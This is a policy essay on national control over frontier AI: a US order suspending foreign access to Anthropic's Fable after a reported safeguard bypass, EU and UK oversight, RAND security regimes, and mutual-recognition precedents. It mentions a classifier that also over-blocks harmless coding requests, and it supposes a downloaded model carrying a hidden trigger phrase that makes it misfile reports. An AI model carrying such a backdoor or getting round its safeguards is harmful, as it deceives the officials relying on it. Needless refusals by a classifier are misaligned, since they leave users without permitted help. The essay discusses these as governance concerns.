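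In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

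Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The company presents these as its own commitments, which partly continue earlier work. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That word could cover much more than one software bypass, and other developers can learn little from it about how to end a similar order.

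### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to extend such controls to AI models and access to them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main weaknesses in the order's legal basis. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreign nationals from all countries. The order also treated a foreigner's use of the model in the United States as an export. American law does treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, but someone who uses Fable receives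 answers to questions, not the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The department had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Distillation seems a weak reason to treat access to Fable as an export. It means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, and the government could argue that it lets users extract the model's abilities. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But the same rules do not treat sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original source code from it.

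The Commerce Department also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The members of Congress asked whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying such technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

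No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued on 23 June to have it cancelled (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). A government can therefore impose such an order, lift it before a judge rules, and remain free to impose another.

The interior ministry would have a weaker legal argument than Legion did. It plans to run its model on its own servers, so the developer would have to send it the weights. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology.

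### Was the government right to act?

The best case for the order starts with the model's abilities. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable had the same underlying abilities, so only its safeguards kept them from the public. A small bypass might have been the first sign of a larger one, and officials had little time to find out. Anthropic also agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and set out in law.

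The evidence looked much weaker after Anthropic compared Fable with other models. It tested eight, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but any competent examiner could have checked it quickly. If the result is correct, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to another model.

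The timing matters because a serious flaw does more harm each day the model stays available. Suspending the model makes sense if the probability that the flaw is serious, multiplied by the extra daily harm a serious flaw would cause, is greater than the daily cost of switching the model off. To use invented figures, suppose a reported flaw has a 10 per cent chance of being serious, a serious flaw would cause $200 million of extra harm a day, and switching the model off would cost $10 million a day. The expected harm is then $20 million a day, so the government should suspend the model even though the flaw is probably minor.

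But if tests show after two days that other models offer attackers the same help, H falls almost to zero and the suspension should end. It would have cost $20 million by then, compared with $180 million after 18 days. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short suspension if someone is ready to check the evidence at once. In June, no published procedure assigned this check to anyone or set a deadline for it.

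The scope of the order is harder to defend than its speed. Amazon's technique bypassed Fable's safeguards, so it was not evidence against Mythos, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to selected partners. Restricting access by nationality also made little sense as a response to a bypass that an American criminal could use equally well. The restriction would make more sense if the government feared foreign spies, but Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

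The shutdown also took the models away from people who used them for defence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

Some critics suspect retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Rasser does not rely on that theory, because he thinks even a sound technical case needs a proper process. A published process would also help outsiders test the suspicion, because they could see whether officials treated other companies the same way.

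### The European alternative

The EU AI Act requires more of the decision to be made before the sale and sets out the procedure in published law. The provider of a high-risk AI system must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including most uses in policing and border control, the provider does this assessment itself. Some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside examiner if the provider has not fully applied recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval process, which often involves an outside examiner.

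A buyer could easily overestimate what this checking involves. When the provider does it, the result is first-party evidence, much like a supplier's own assurance case. Its advantage over such a case is that the law specifies what the provider must document, and authorities can demand the documents later.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it excludes many of the uses in which secrecy already weakens outside checks. If an interior ministry in the EU also used its model to sort reports of ordinary crime, that use could fall under the Act, because the model would no longer be used exclusively for those purposes. The supplier might argue that sorting is only preparatory and therefore not high-risk, but that exemption is not available if the system profiles people.

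An amendment in 2026 postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A ministry that buys a system before the relevant date cannot assume the system has had a conformity assessment under the Act.

European authorities can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous system. They must state their grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. A European order like the one in June could have been just as sudden, but Anthropic would have received written reasons and a right to reply.

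For general-purpose models such as Fable, the EU's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations with independent experts. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine a developer that refuses, which can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this published legal basis with the American order's classified threshold. It also notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining the term.

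### A statutory review agency

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, using the same process for every developer of comparable models. The agency would have its own emergency powers, enough staff and money, and safeguards against capture. Allies would eventually recognise each other's reviews. In June, such an agency could have tested Amazon's technique on Fable and its rivals, then ordered a fix for the particular bypass before considering a worldwide shutdown.

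Critics would object that the industry could capture the agency, or that whoever holds power could politicise it. Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to capture, because one company's unchecked claims about another led to a worldwide shutdown. The company that made the claims builds its own AI models, but it also sells access to Anthropic's.

This is a good argument against the present system, but it does not show that an agency would be harder to capture. The agency would hire from the same small group of experts as developers and auditors, and large companies could afford to send more people to argue their case. Its main advantage would be a written record. If the agency had to publish its reasons and courts could review them, outsiders would have a better chance of noticing a biased decision than they do when a chief executive speaks privately to a minister.

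A new agency would also change little if the Commerce Department could still act alone. A commerce secretary who disliked the agency's finding could send another "is informed" letter, so Congress would have to limit the use of export controls on models the agency had reviewed. A foreign ministry would still depend on an American agency whose duty would be to protect American security.

### RAND's three models

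*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examined seven US security regimes in industries including nuclear, chemicals and health care. It found that such regimes work less well if any of four elements is weak: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks on compliance, or penalties. It then set out three regimes designed for AI developers.

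| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new institute in the Commerce Department | A federal programme in the government's purchasing agency | Committees of an industry consortium |
| Whom it covers | All high-risk developers | Developers that want to sell to federal agencies | Developers that choose to join |
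| Evidence | Inspections, audits, risk reports and government attempts to break in | Outside audits, regular scans and incident reports | Outside audits, regular scans and incident reports |
| Penalties | Correction plans, graduated penalties, public disclosure, suspension | Correction plans, loss of authorisation | Correction plans, public disclosure, loss of certificate |
| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium-low |
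| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low |

The ratings in the last two rows are Mitch and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. June's events support their emphasis on penalties that increase in stages. With government-enforced standards, officials could have ordered a correction plan and fined Anthropic if it did nothing, with suspension as a last resort. With authorisation for federal use, they could have stopped federal agencies from using Fable, but everyone else could have kept using both the model and the bypass. An industry consortium could have withdrawn a certificate, which might have embarrassed Anthropic but would not have stopped it from selling the model.

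All three regimes are about protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and tampering, not about how well the systems perform. Industry certification has weaker standards, but it might be the most directly useful to the interior ministry because the proposal includes a public register that foreign buyers could read.

Mitch and colleagues also describe a fourth approach, in which companies regulate themselves and cooperate with the government voluntarily. They rate it low for both security and compliance, and it is the closest match to current American policy. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. After a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire an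 external auditor by the end of the month and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). If the pledge is only morally binding, a company that misses either date will not have broken the law.

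## What national control requires

American officials decided when foreign users lost access to Fable and when they could have it back. Politicians in other countries have responded by promising "sovereign AI". The phrase can mean that a state owns the machines, keeps its data at home, can evaluate the system, or can keep using the system or replace it. A state can have some of these without the others, as the interior ministry's purchase shows.

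| Part of sovereignty | Question that tests it | The ministry's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Who controls the machines that run the model? | The ministry does. The servers stand in its own building |
| Data | Can anyone abroad obtain the reports? | No. The servers have no outside connection |
| Evaluation | Could the ministry's examiners find a serious flaw without the developer's help? | Only some flaws. They can test the model on old reports but cannot see how the developer trained it |
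| Continued use | If the developer withdrew tomorrow, how soon could another model sort the reports? | Nobody knows. The licence needs renewing every 90 days, and the ministry has not tested a replacement |

A country can keep all its reports on its own soil and still lose the use of the model that sorts them. If the developer's government barred the developer from supplying foreign customers, the ministry would keep its servers and data, but the developer could no longer renew the licence, and within 90 days officers would be sorting reports by hand. Even without a licence check, the model would receive no more updates or security fixes.

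Conversely, a ministry might rent foreign servers to run a model whose weights it has downloaded, with a second provider ready to take over within a week. It could examine the model closely and would be hard to cut off, but it would own no servers and its reports would be stored abroad. That would be unacceptable for secret reports, but a ministry that handles only public documents might reasonably prefer this arrangement.

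### How much control is worth paying for

Supporters of strong sovereignty want the whole chain, from chips to models, under national or European control. EuroStack, a 2025 proposal of this kind, put the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. The supporters' best evidence is the June shutdown, because neither contracts nor alliances protected the foreign users who lost access.

The main difficulty with national models is cost. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply that the cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles each year. If that continued for a decade, the tenth year would cost at least as much as the first nine combined, so a state could keep up for most of the decade and still have to give up near the end. A national model that fell behind might be good enough to sort reports, but someone would have to check that it was. A domestic developer can hide a bad result as easily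 as a foreign developer can, and officials may hesitate to fail a company that their own government has funded.

Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, and CEPS, one in Brussels, argue instead for managed interdependence. They think almost no country can control every layer of AI, so each should decide where it most needs control and rely on several partners for the rest. This is much cheaper, and it fits Belli's more modest test of whether a state can switch providers and impose conditions. But interdependence protects a state only if its partners would also lose something by breaking the arrangement, and the interior ministry depends on the American developer far more than the reverse.

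A third group warns that sovereignty easily becomes an excuse for protecting local companies. Early drafts of an EU certification scheme for cloud services would have reserved the top level for providers beyond the reach of non-EU law, which would have excluded the big American companies. Several member states and American industry groups objected, and a 2024 draft dropped the requirement. A buyer can test its own motives by asking whether a rule would also apply to a domestic supplier with the same weakness. A rule that lets a ministry keep running the installed version until the contract ends would apply to every supplier. Requiring a domestic headquarters excludes only foreign suppliers, but it is not always protectionist, because a foreign headquarters exposes a supplier to foreign orders.

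Others think independent evaluation matters most. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, called checking AI companies "the job of democratic institutions" in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that some uses, especially in critical infrastructure, will require "sovereign assurance" from domestic firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. The strongest reason to put evaluation first is that the other parts depend on it. Without it, a state cannot tell whether the national model it paid for works, or whether a replacement would miss more warnings than the original.

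Evaluation alone is not enough, though, because a ministry with excellent examiners but no second model would have been just as stuck in June. The interior ministry lacks evaluation and continued use, which are also the parts it could improve without building an industry.

### Scoring sovereignty in a purchase

In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a €180 million purchase of cloud services. It rates each bid from level 0 to level 4 on eight objectives. At level 0, parties outside the EU have exclusive control. At level 2, EU law applies and the EU can enforce it, but important foreign dependencies remain. At level 4, the EU has complete control and there are no critical foreign dependencies. The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective, rejects any bid that misses a minimum, and uses a weighted score to help rank the rest.

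The Commission calculates that score from detailed answers under each objective. A small ministry could calculate a simpler score from the levels themselves. If w is an objective's weight in per cent and L is the bid's level for that objective, the score is the sum of w × L ÷ 4 over all eight objectives. In the table below, the weights are the Commission's and the levels are invented. "Home" means the ministry's own country and any others whose laws it trusts.

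| Objective | Weight | Question for the buyer | Foreign model, ministry's servers | Downloaded model, domestic operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15 | Who owns the supplier and could buy it? | 1 | 3 |
| Legal | 10 | Can a foreign government give it orders? | 1 | 3 |
| Data and AI | 10 | Who controls the data and the AI that uses it? | 3 | 3 |
| Operational | 15 | Could people at home run it without the supplier? | 2 | 4 |
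| Supply chain | 20 | Where do the parts and software come from? | 1 | 1 |
| Technology | 15 | Is it open enough to inspect and move? | 1 | 3 |
| Security and compliance | 10 | Who handles security, and who may audit it? | 3 | 2 |
| Environment | 5 | How much energy and material does it need? | 3 | 3 |
| **Score** | **100** | | **41** | **66** |

The minimum levels protect the ministry more than the total score does. A bid at level 0 on legal exposure and level 4 on everything else would score 90 out of 100, even though a foreign government could switch the system off. The weights also allow odd trade-offs, such as making up for a one-level drop on legal exposure with a two-level gain on the environment.

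If the ministry required at least level 2 throughout, both bids would fail because they rely on foreign chips. The ministry would then have to accept level 1 for the supply chain or buy nothing. This is useful because an official would have to sign off on the dependence instead of overlooking it.

The Commission wrote the framework for cloud services, and none of the eight objectives covers whether the buyer can evaluate how a model behaves. Audit rights fall under security and compliance, where strong certificates could make up for weak access. The ministry should therefore make evaluation a pass-or-fail condition. Every bidder must let the ministry's examiners test the exact version the ministry will use, on secret reports, without the bidder watching. The ministry also needs a separate accuracy test, because a system could score 100 for sovereignty and still miss half the warnings.

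### The Huawei centre

Britain has already tried to keep using a foreign supplier while examining its technology at home. In November 2010 a centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to inspect equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British telecoms operators. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes the arrangements.

Huawei owned the centre, so under the ISO/IEC vocabulary its inspections would look like first-party checks. The government tried to make them independent in other ways. All staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. This typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they had it. From 2014 a board oversaw the centre's work. Its chair was the head of Britain's cyber security agency, later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), or another senior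 official from the agency's parent, GCHQ. A Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year.

The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, 24 of them on single products and five on whole installations at British operators. The NCSC was supposed to choose freely which products the centre examined, but a contractual matter limited that choice during 2020, and the HCSEC Oversight Board objected. Ownership therefore had a limited effect on the centre's work, even though the board and the auditors were satisfied that the centre operated independently.

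Inspectors also had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code in use. Programmers write source code, which other software builds into a binary, the version that a machine runs. To check that the two match, an inspector builds the source code again and compares the result with the binary installed in the network. The centre struggled to do this because Huawei's build process was complicated and poorly controlled, and the same source code did not reliably produce the same binary. The installed version could therefore have contained a flaw or a back door that was not in the code the inspectors read. By 2020, ten years after the centre opened, the board was reporting that progress on this problem was in line with expectations.

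The board's conclusions grew more cautious over time. Its *2016 Annual Report* found that the arrangements had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks. For 2017–18, the board could give "only limited assurance" of this. The board attributed its concerns to problems that the centre's own work had exposed, so the change does not mean that the inspections had stopped working. A less capable centre might have missed the problems and gone on giving full assurance.

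Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) summarises the most detailed of these criticisms, published in March 2019. The board found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, but they were not thought to come from Chinese state interference. One product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common security library, in four versions, so an engineer could easily fix a flaw in one copy and leave it in others.

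### Why Britain removed the equipment anyway

In January 2020 the government had all of this evidence and still decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks. In July it reversed that decision, although the inspection findings had barely changed. It banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

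American policy had changed in May, when the United States restricted Huawei's use of American technology to design and make chips. Huawei would have had to redesign its products around other components, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of assuring them. Washington and the governing party's own members of parliament also pressed the government to reverse its earlier decision. Nobody outside government can say how much each factor counted, but the inspections alone cannot explain two opposite decisions in one year.

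The centre also could not have settled the political question of whether Chinese law could force Huawei to help Chinese intelligence. Inspectors can look for back doors in existing software, but this does not show what a government might later order the company to do. IT World Canada noted that the board's 2020 report, like earlier ones, did not address the allegation.

Checking that the installed model is the one examined should be easier for the ministry than it was for Huawei's inspectors, because the ministry will hold the weights and can compare a digital fingerprint of its file with one from the examiner's. But Huawei's inspectors could read the code, whereas the ministry's examiners would have to rely mostly on tests. Huawei accepted the centre because it wanted to sell in a market that Britain could close, and a mid-sized ministry has much less to offer a frontier developer.

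### The dispute over UK AISI's access

UK AISI had no such arrangement with American developers. They voluntarily let it test new models before release, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to compel them. For a while this worked well. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

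Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could get early access to new Anthropic and OpenAI models, though the White House called the arrangement voluntary.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. It did not say whether leaving out the institute was its own choice. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time and let UK AISI test it before release.

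Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold their new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

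*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports the American reasons. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. The security argument has some force, because a model that can find flaws in software may find them in American power stations, and officials might want those fixed before anyone abroad, even an ally, runs the same tests. It would be more convincing if the companies had not already launched the models by the time the request became public.

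Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more of this. He thinks Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that need early access can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies and that only Washington would review frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In public, the British government responded mildly, saying that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Miles Brundage, who led the work on AI Assurance Levels, called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and argued that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its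 American counterpart, CAISI. If he is right about capacity, the United States was also depriving itself of some of the best testing available.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' account, which included no comment from the White House or the two companies. The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the hold itself may have lasted longer. Access continued afterwards. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, for which it had tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards switched off, something an ordinary customer cannot do.

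### What a middle power can do

A middle power, here a state with some money and skill but no frontier developer of its own, could start by passing a law. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued during the dispute that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The day after the Telegraph's report, Britain's AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He compared UK AISI with the factory inspectorate, which Britain created in 1833 because its earlier child labour laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. UK AISI, by contrast, already has more than a hundred technical experts but no legal right of access to AI developers.

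Britain could pass a law making testing by UK AISI a condition of selling a model in the country. Such a law would work better against a reluctant company than against the company's government. If the US government forbade an American developer to hand over its model, the developer could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market. Britain's market is large enough that a developer would hesitate to do this, but a smaller country might lose the product.

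The ministry can use its purchasing leverage without a new law. It could insist on notice before any interruption, a licence that keeps working until the contract ends, and access for its examiners before each update. It should receive the weights and any licence files at the start, because an export order could prevent the developer from sending them later. One ministry's contract is too small to win many concessions from a frontier developer. Several governments buying together on the same terms would have a better chance, provided none of them accepted a discount to sign a separate deal.

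Domestic examiners are worth having whatever happens to early access. They can test the version the ministry has bought, on its own reports and in its own languages, which no foreign institute is likely to do. They could use Inspect, the free evaluation software from UK AISI that the institute and several of its foreign counterparts already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set the requirements for sovereign assurance, that UKAS certify the firms that meet them, and that government contracts give those firms steady work. They accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit and that this could overstretch its technical staff.

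Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, best protect continued use because nobody can recall a copy once the ministry has it. They used to be a poor substitute for closed models, but UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Neither result measures how well a model sorts intelligence reports, but that task probably does not need the newest model.

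A standby model can be useful even if it performs worse than the main model. In the earlier example, the ministry's model missed about 3 of each day's 20 urgent reports, and officers working alone missed 8. Over a 90-day interruption, officers would miss about 450 more reports than the model. If a downloaded standby missed 6 a day and took five days to start up, the extra misses would fall to about 280. The ministry has to test the standby beforehand on the same old reports to find out whether it misses 6 a day or many more.

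Using an open-weight model has drawbacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that GLM-5.2 lagged far behind on safety and that no developer can enforce safeguards after a download. The ministry has little reason to worry about its own staff misusing a model that can only sort text, but attackers can download the same model and practise attacks on it in private for as long as they like. The developer could also have trained it to misfile reports that contain a certain phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase would be unlikely to discover this. For that reason, the ministry might prefer a model from a friendlier country, even if it scored somewhat lower.

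A second commercial supplier from the same country as the first adds less protection than it seems to. Suppose each of two American suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of cutting off the ministry in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 1 per cent. If half of each supplier's risk comes from government orders that would cover every American developer, the chance of losing both rises to about 5 per cent. The June order named one company, but the September request went to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

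The ministry should begin with its own examiners and a tested standby, since it can pay for both and needs nobody's permission. Better contract terms can follow at the next renewal, and a law, if parliament passes one, would mainly help with models already on sale. Early access to the most capable American models, by contrast, depends on the developers and the White House. UK AISI regained its access in October on the same voluntary terms as before, so either could end it again.

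## Accepting another country's approval

The interior ministry will never be able to repeat everything that a large foreign testing institute does, so it has to decide when to rely on that institute's findings. Governments faced the same decision about aircraft and computer security products decades ago. Many of them signed mutual recognition agreements, under which one country accepts another's tests or certificates in place of its own.

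Such an agreement usually has five parts:

- shared standards, so that a pass means roughly the same thing in each country;
- peer review, in which each country inspects the other's examiners;
- a defined scope, which lists the approvals that each country will accept;
- reserved exceptions, often for national security, where each country still decides for itself;
- a way to suspend trust without ending the whole agreement.

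### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the EU. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, a treaty in force since May 2011, requires each side to accept the other's findings on terms set out in the annexes. European and American rules remain separate, and the annexes address the differences between them. Each agency may take part in the other's internal quality checks.

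Each side kept the right to choose its own level of safety and to act immediately against a danger, provided it tells the other within 15 days. If they disagree about an approval, they must start talks within 45 days. If the talks fail, either side can stop accepting the disputed kind of finding after 30 days' written notice. Approvals from before the suspension remain valid, so airlines would not have to ground aircraft over the dispute.

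The treaty also covers delegation, in which a regulator lets a manufacturer's own staff do some of the checking. Each side agreed to treat findings made under the other's existing delegation system as if the regulator had made them itself. Europe could therefore accept an American aircraft based partly on the manufacturer's own checks.

How much the second agency reviews depends on the design. EASA's *FAQ n.44038* (2018) describes three routes. The second agency accepts minor changes automatically. For some other approvals, it issues its own certificate based on the first agency's, without any technical work. For major changes, it does a technical review but focuses on a list of items that matter most for safety.

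### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts.

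The FAA had delegated part of the certification to Boeing under a programme that Congress had mandated. Good Morning America reported that critics saw this as a conflict of interest. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

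EASA had also approved the aircraft, under an earlier version of the joint procedures. But according to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately flagged MCAS to the agency as new or critical. A selective second check works only if someone tells the second examiner where to look, and EASA relied for that on the people who had misjudged the danger. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament that the treaty had gradually reduced European involvement in projects that the FAA approved (AIN, *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service*, 2021).

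After the second crash, other countries grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. EASA did so on 12 March 2019 and Canada on 13 March, which left the United States as the last major user, according to a press report cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA grounded the aircraft later that day. Europe did not need American consent because the treaty left each side free to act on safety. Without that exception, the EU would have had to spend weeks on talks and notice while the aircraft kept flying.

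EASA then did its own review, which took about 20 experts around 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They examined the whole flight control system, flew the aircraft themselves and audited both Boeing and the company that supplied the flight control computer. They found that a fault in one bundle of wires could also force the nose down, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Boeing had to separate the wires.

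The FAA approved the modified aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021. Ky said that EASA had done its own flight tests and "did not rely on others". This was true except for one type of failure, for which EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic had limited its time in Boeing's simulator.

The wiring fault shows that a second examiner can find what the first one missed, but it does not show that Europe should have checked everything itself from the start. EASA was looking at an aircraft model that had crashed twice, and it knew which system to start with. A routine second check in 2017 might have missed MCAS even with full information. EASA also could not put 33 years of work into every change to every American aircraft. The two sides kept the treaty, and the latest version of the procedures took effect in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU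 Safety Agreement*.

A narrower lesson from the case for buyers of AI is to ask who did the testing behind a foreign approval. If an ally's institute reports that a model is safe, but it mostly reviewed the developer's test results, a government that accepts the report is trusting the developer.

### Secure computing products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests the product, and a national body issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the other members accept the certificate. The Common Criteria website lists 36 members, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them.

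A certificate carries an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product, not how secure it is. At EAL 2, the laboratory tests the product and studies its basic design. At EAL 4, it also examines source code, and at EAL 7, the developer must provide a mathematical proof about the design.

Members accept each other's certificates only at the lower assurance levels. The limit is EAL 2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, or EAL 4 if the product follows a shared profile, a detailed set of requirements and tests that an international group has written for one type of product. Without such a profile, a certificate at EAL 3 or higher counts abroad as EAL 2. The members' first arrangement, from 2000, covered any product up to EAL 4, but a new one replaced it in 2014 (BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates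 in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cyber security agency, gives the current terms).

The cap exists because thorough examinations are harder to compare. At the lower levels, two competent laboratories following the same instructions should get much the same result. At higher levels, more depends on the examiner's skill in searching for weaknesses, which a foreign government cannot judge from the certificate. A shared profile makes up for this by setting out what every laboratory should test and how. A smaller group of European states has recognised some certificates above the cap, especially for smart cards, but those states have worked together closely for years.

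Recognition of foreign certificates ends roughly where the stakes become high. A ministry can accept one for an ordinary firewall, but it probably needs its own examiner for the device that protects its most secret messages.

The arrangement lets a member refuse to recognise a certificate when it wants to use the product to protect classified information. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret, also stays largely under national control. The Common Criteria do not cover the strength of cryptographic algorithms, so each country decides which ones it trusts. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security (2025), for example, publishes its own list of algorithms for use in evaluations. Since February 2025, members have had a common way of writing cryptographic requirements, but they do not have to trust the same algorithms.

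National bodies also monitor each other, as BSI's *International recognition of IT security certificates* explains. This takes people and money, and some countries have decided it isn't worth it. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 and New Zealand in 2021. Britain's reasons, given in Common Criteria's *News and Events*, were that few British companies wanted certificates and that testing single products was becoming less relevant to overall security. Britain still accepts other countries' certificates, which is sensible for Britain but works only if some other members keep issuing them.

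Certificates stay on the main list for five years, which would be far too long for an AI model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### What sharing saves, and what it risks

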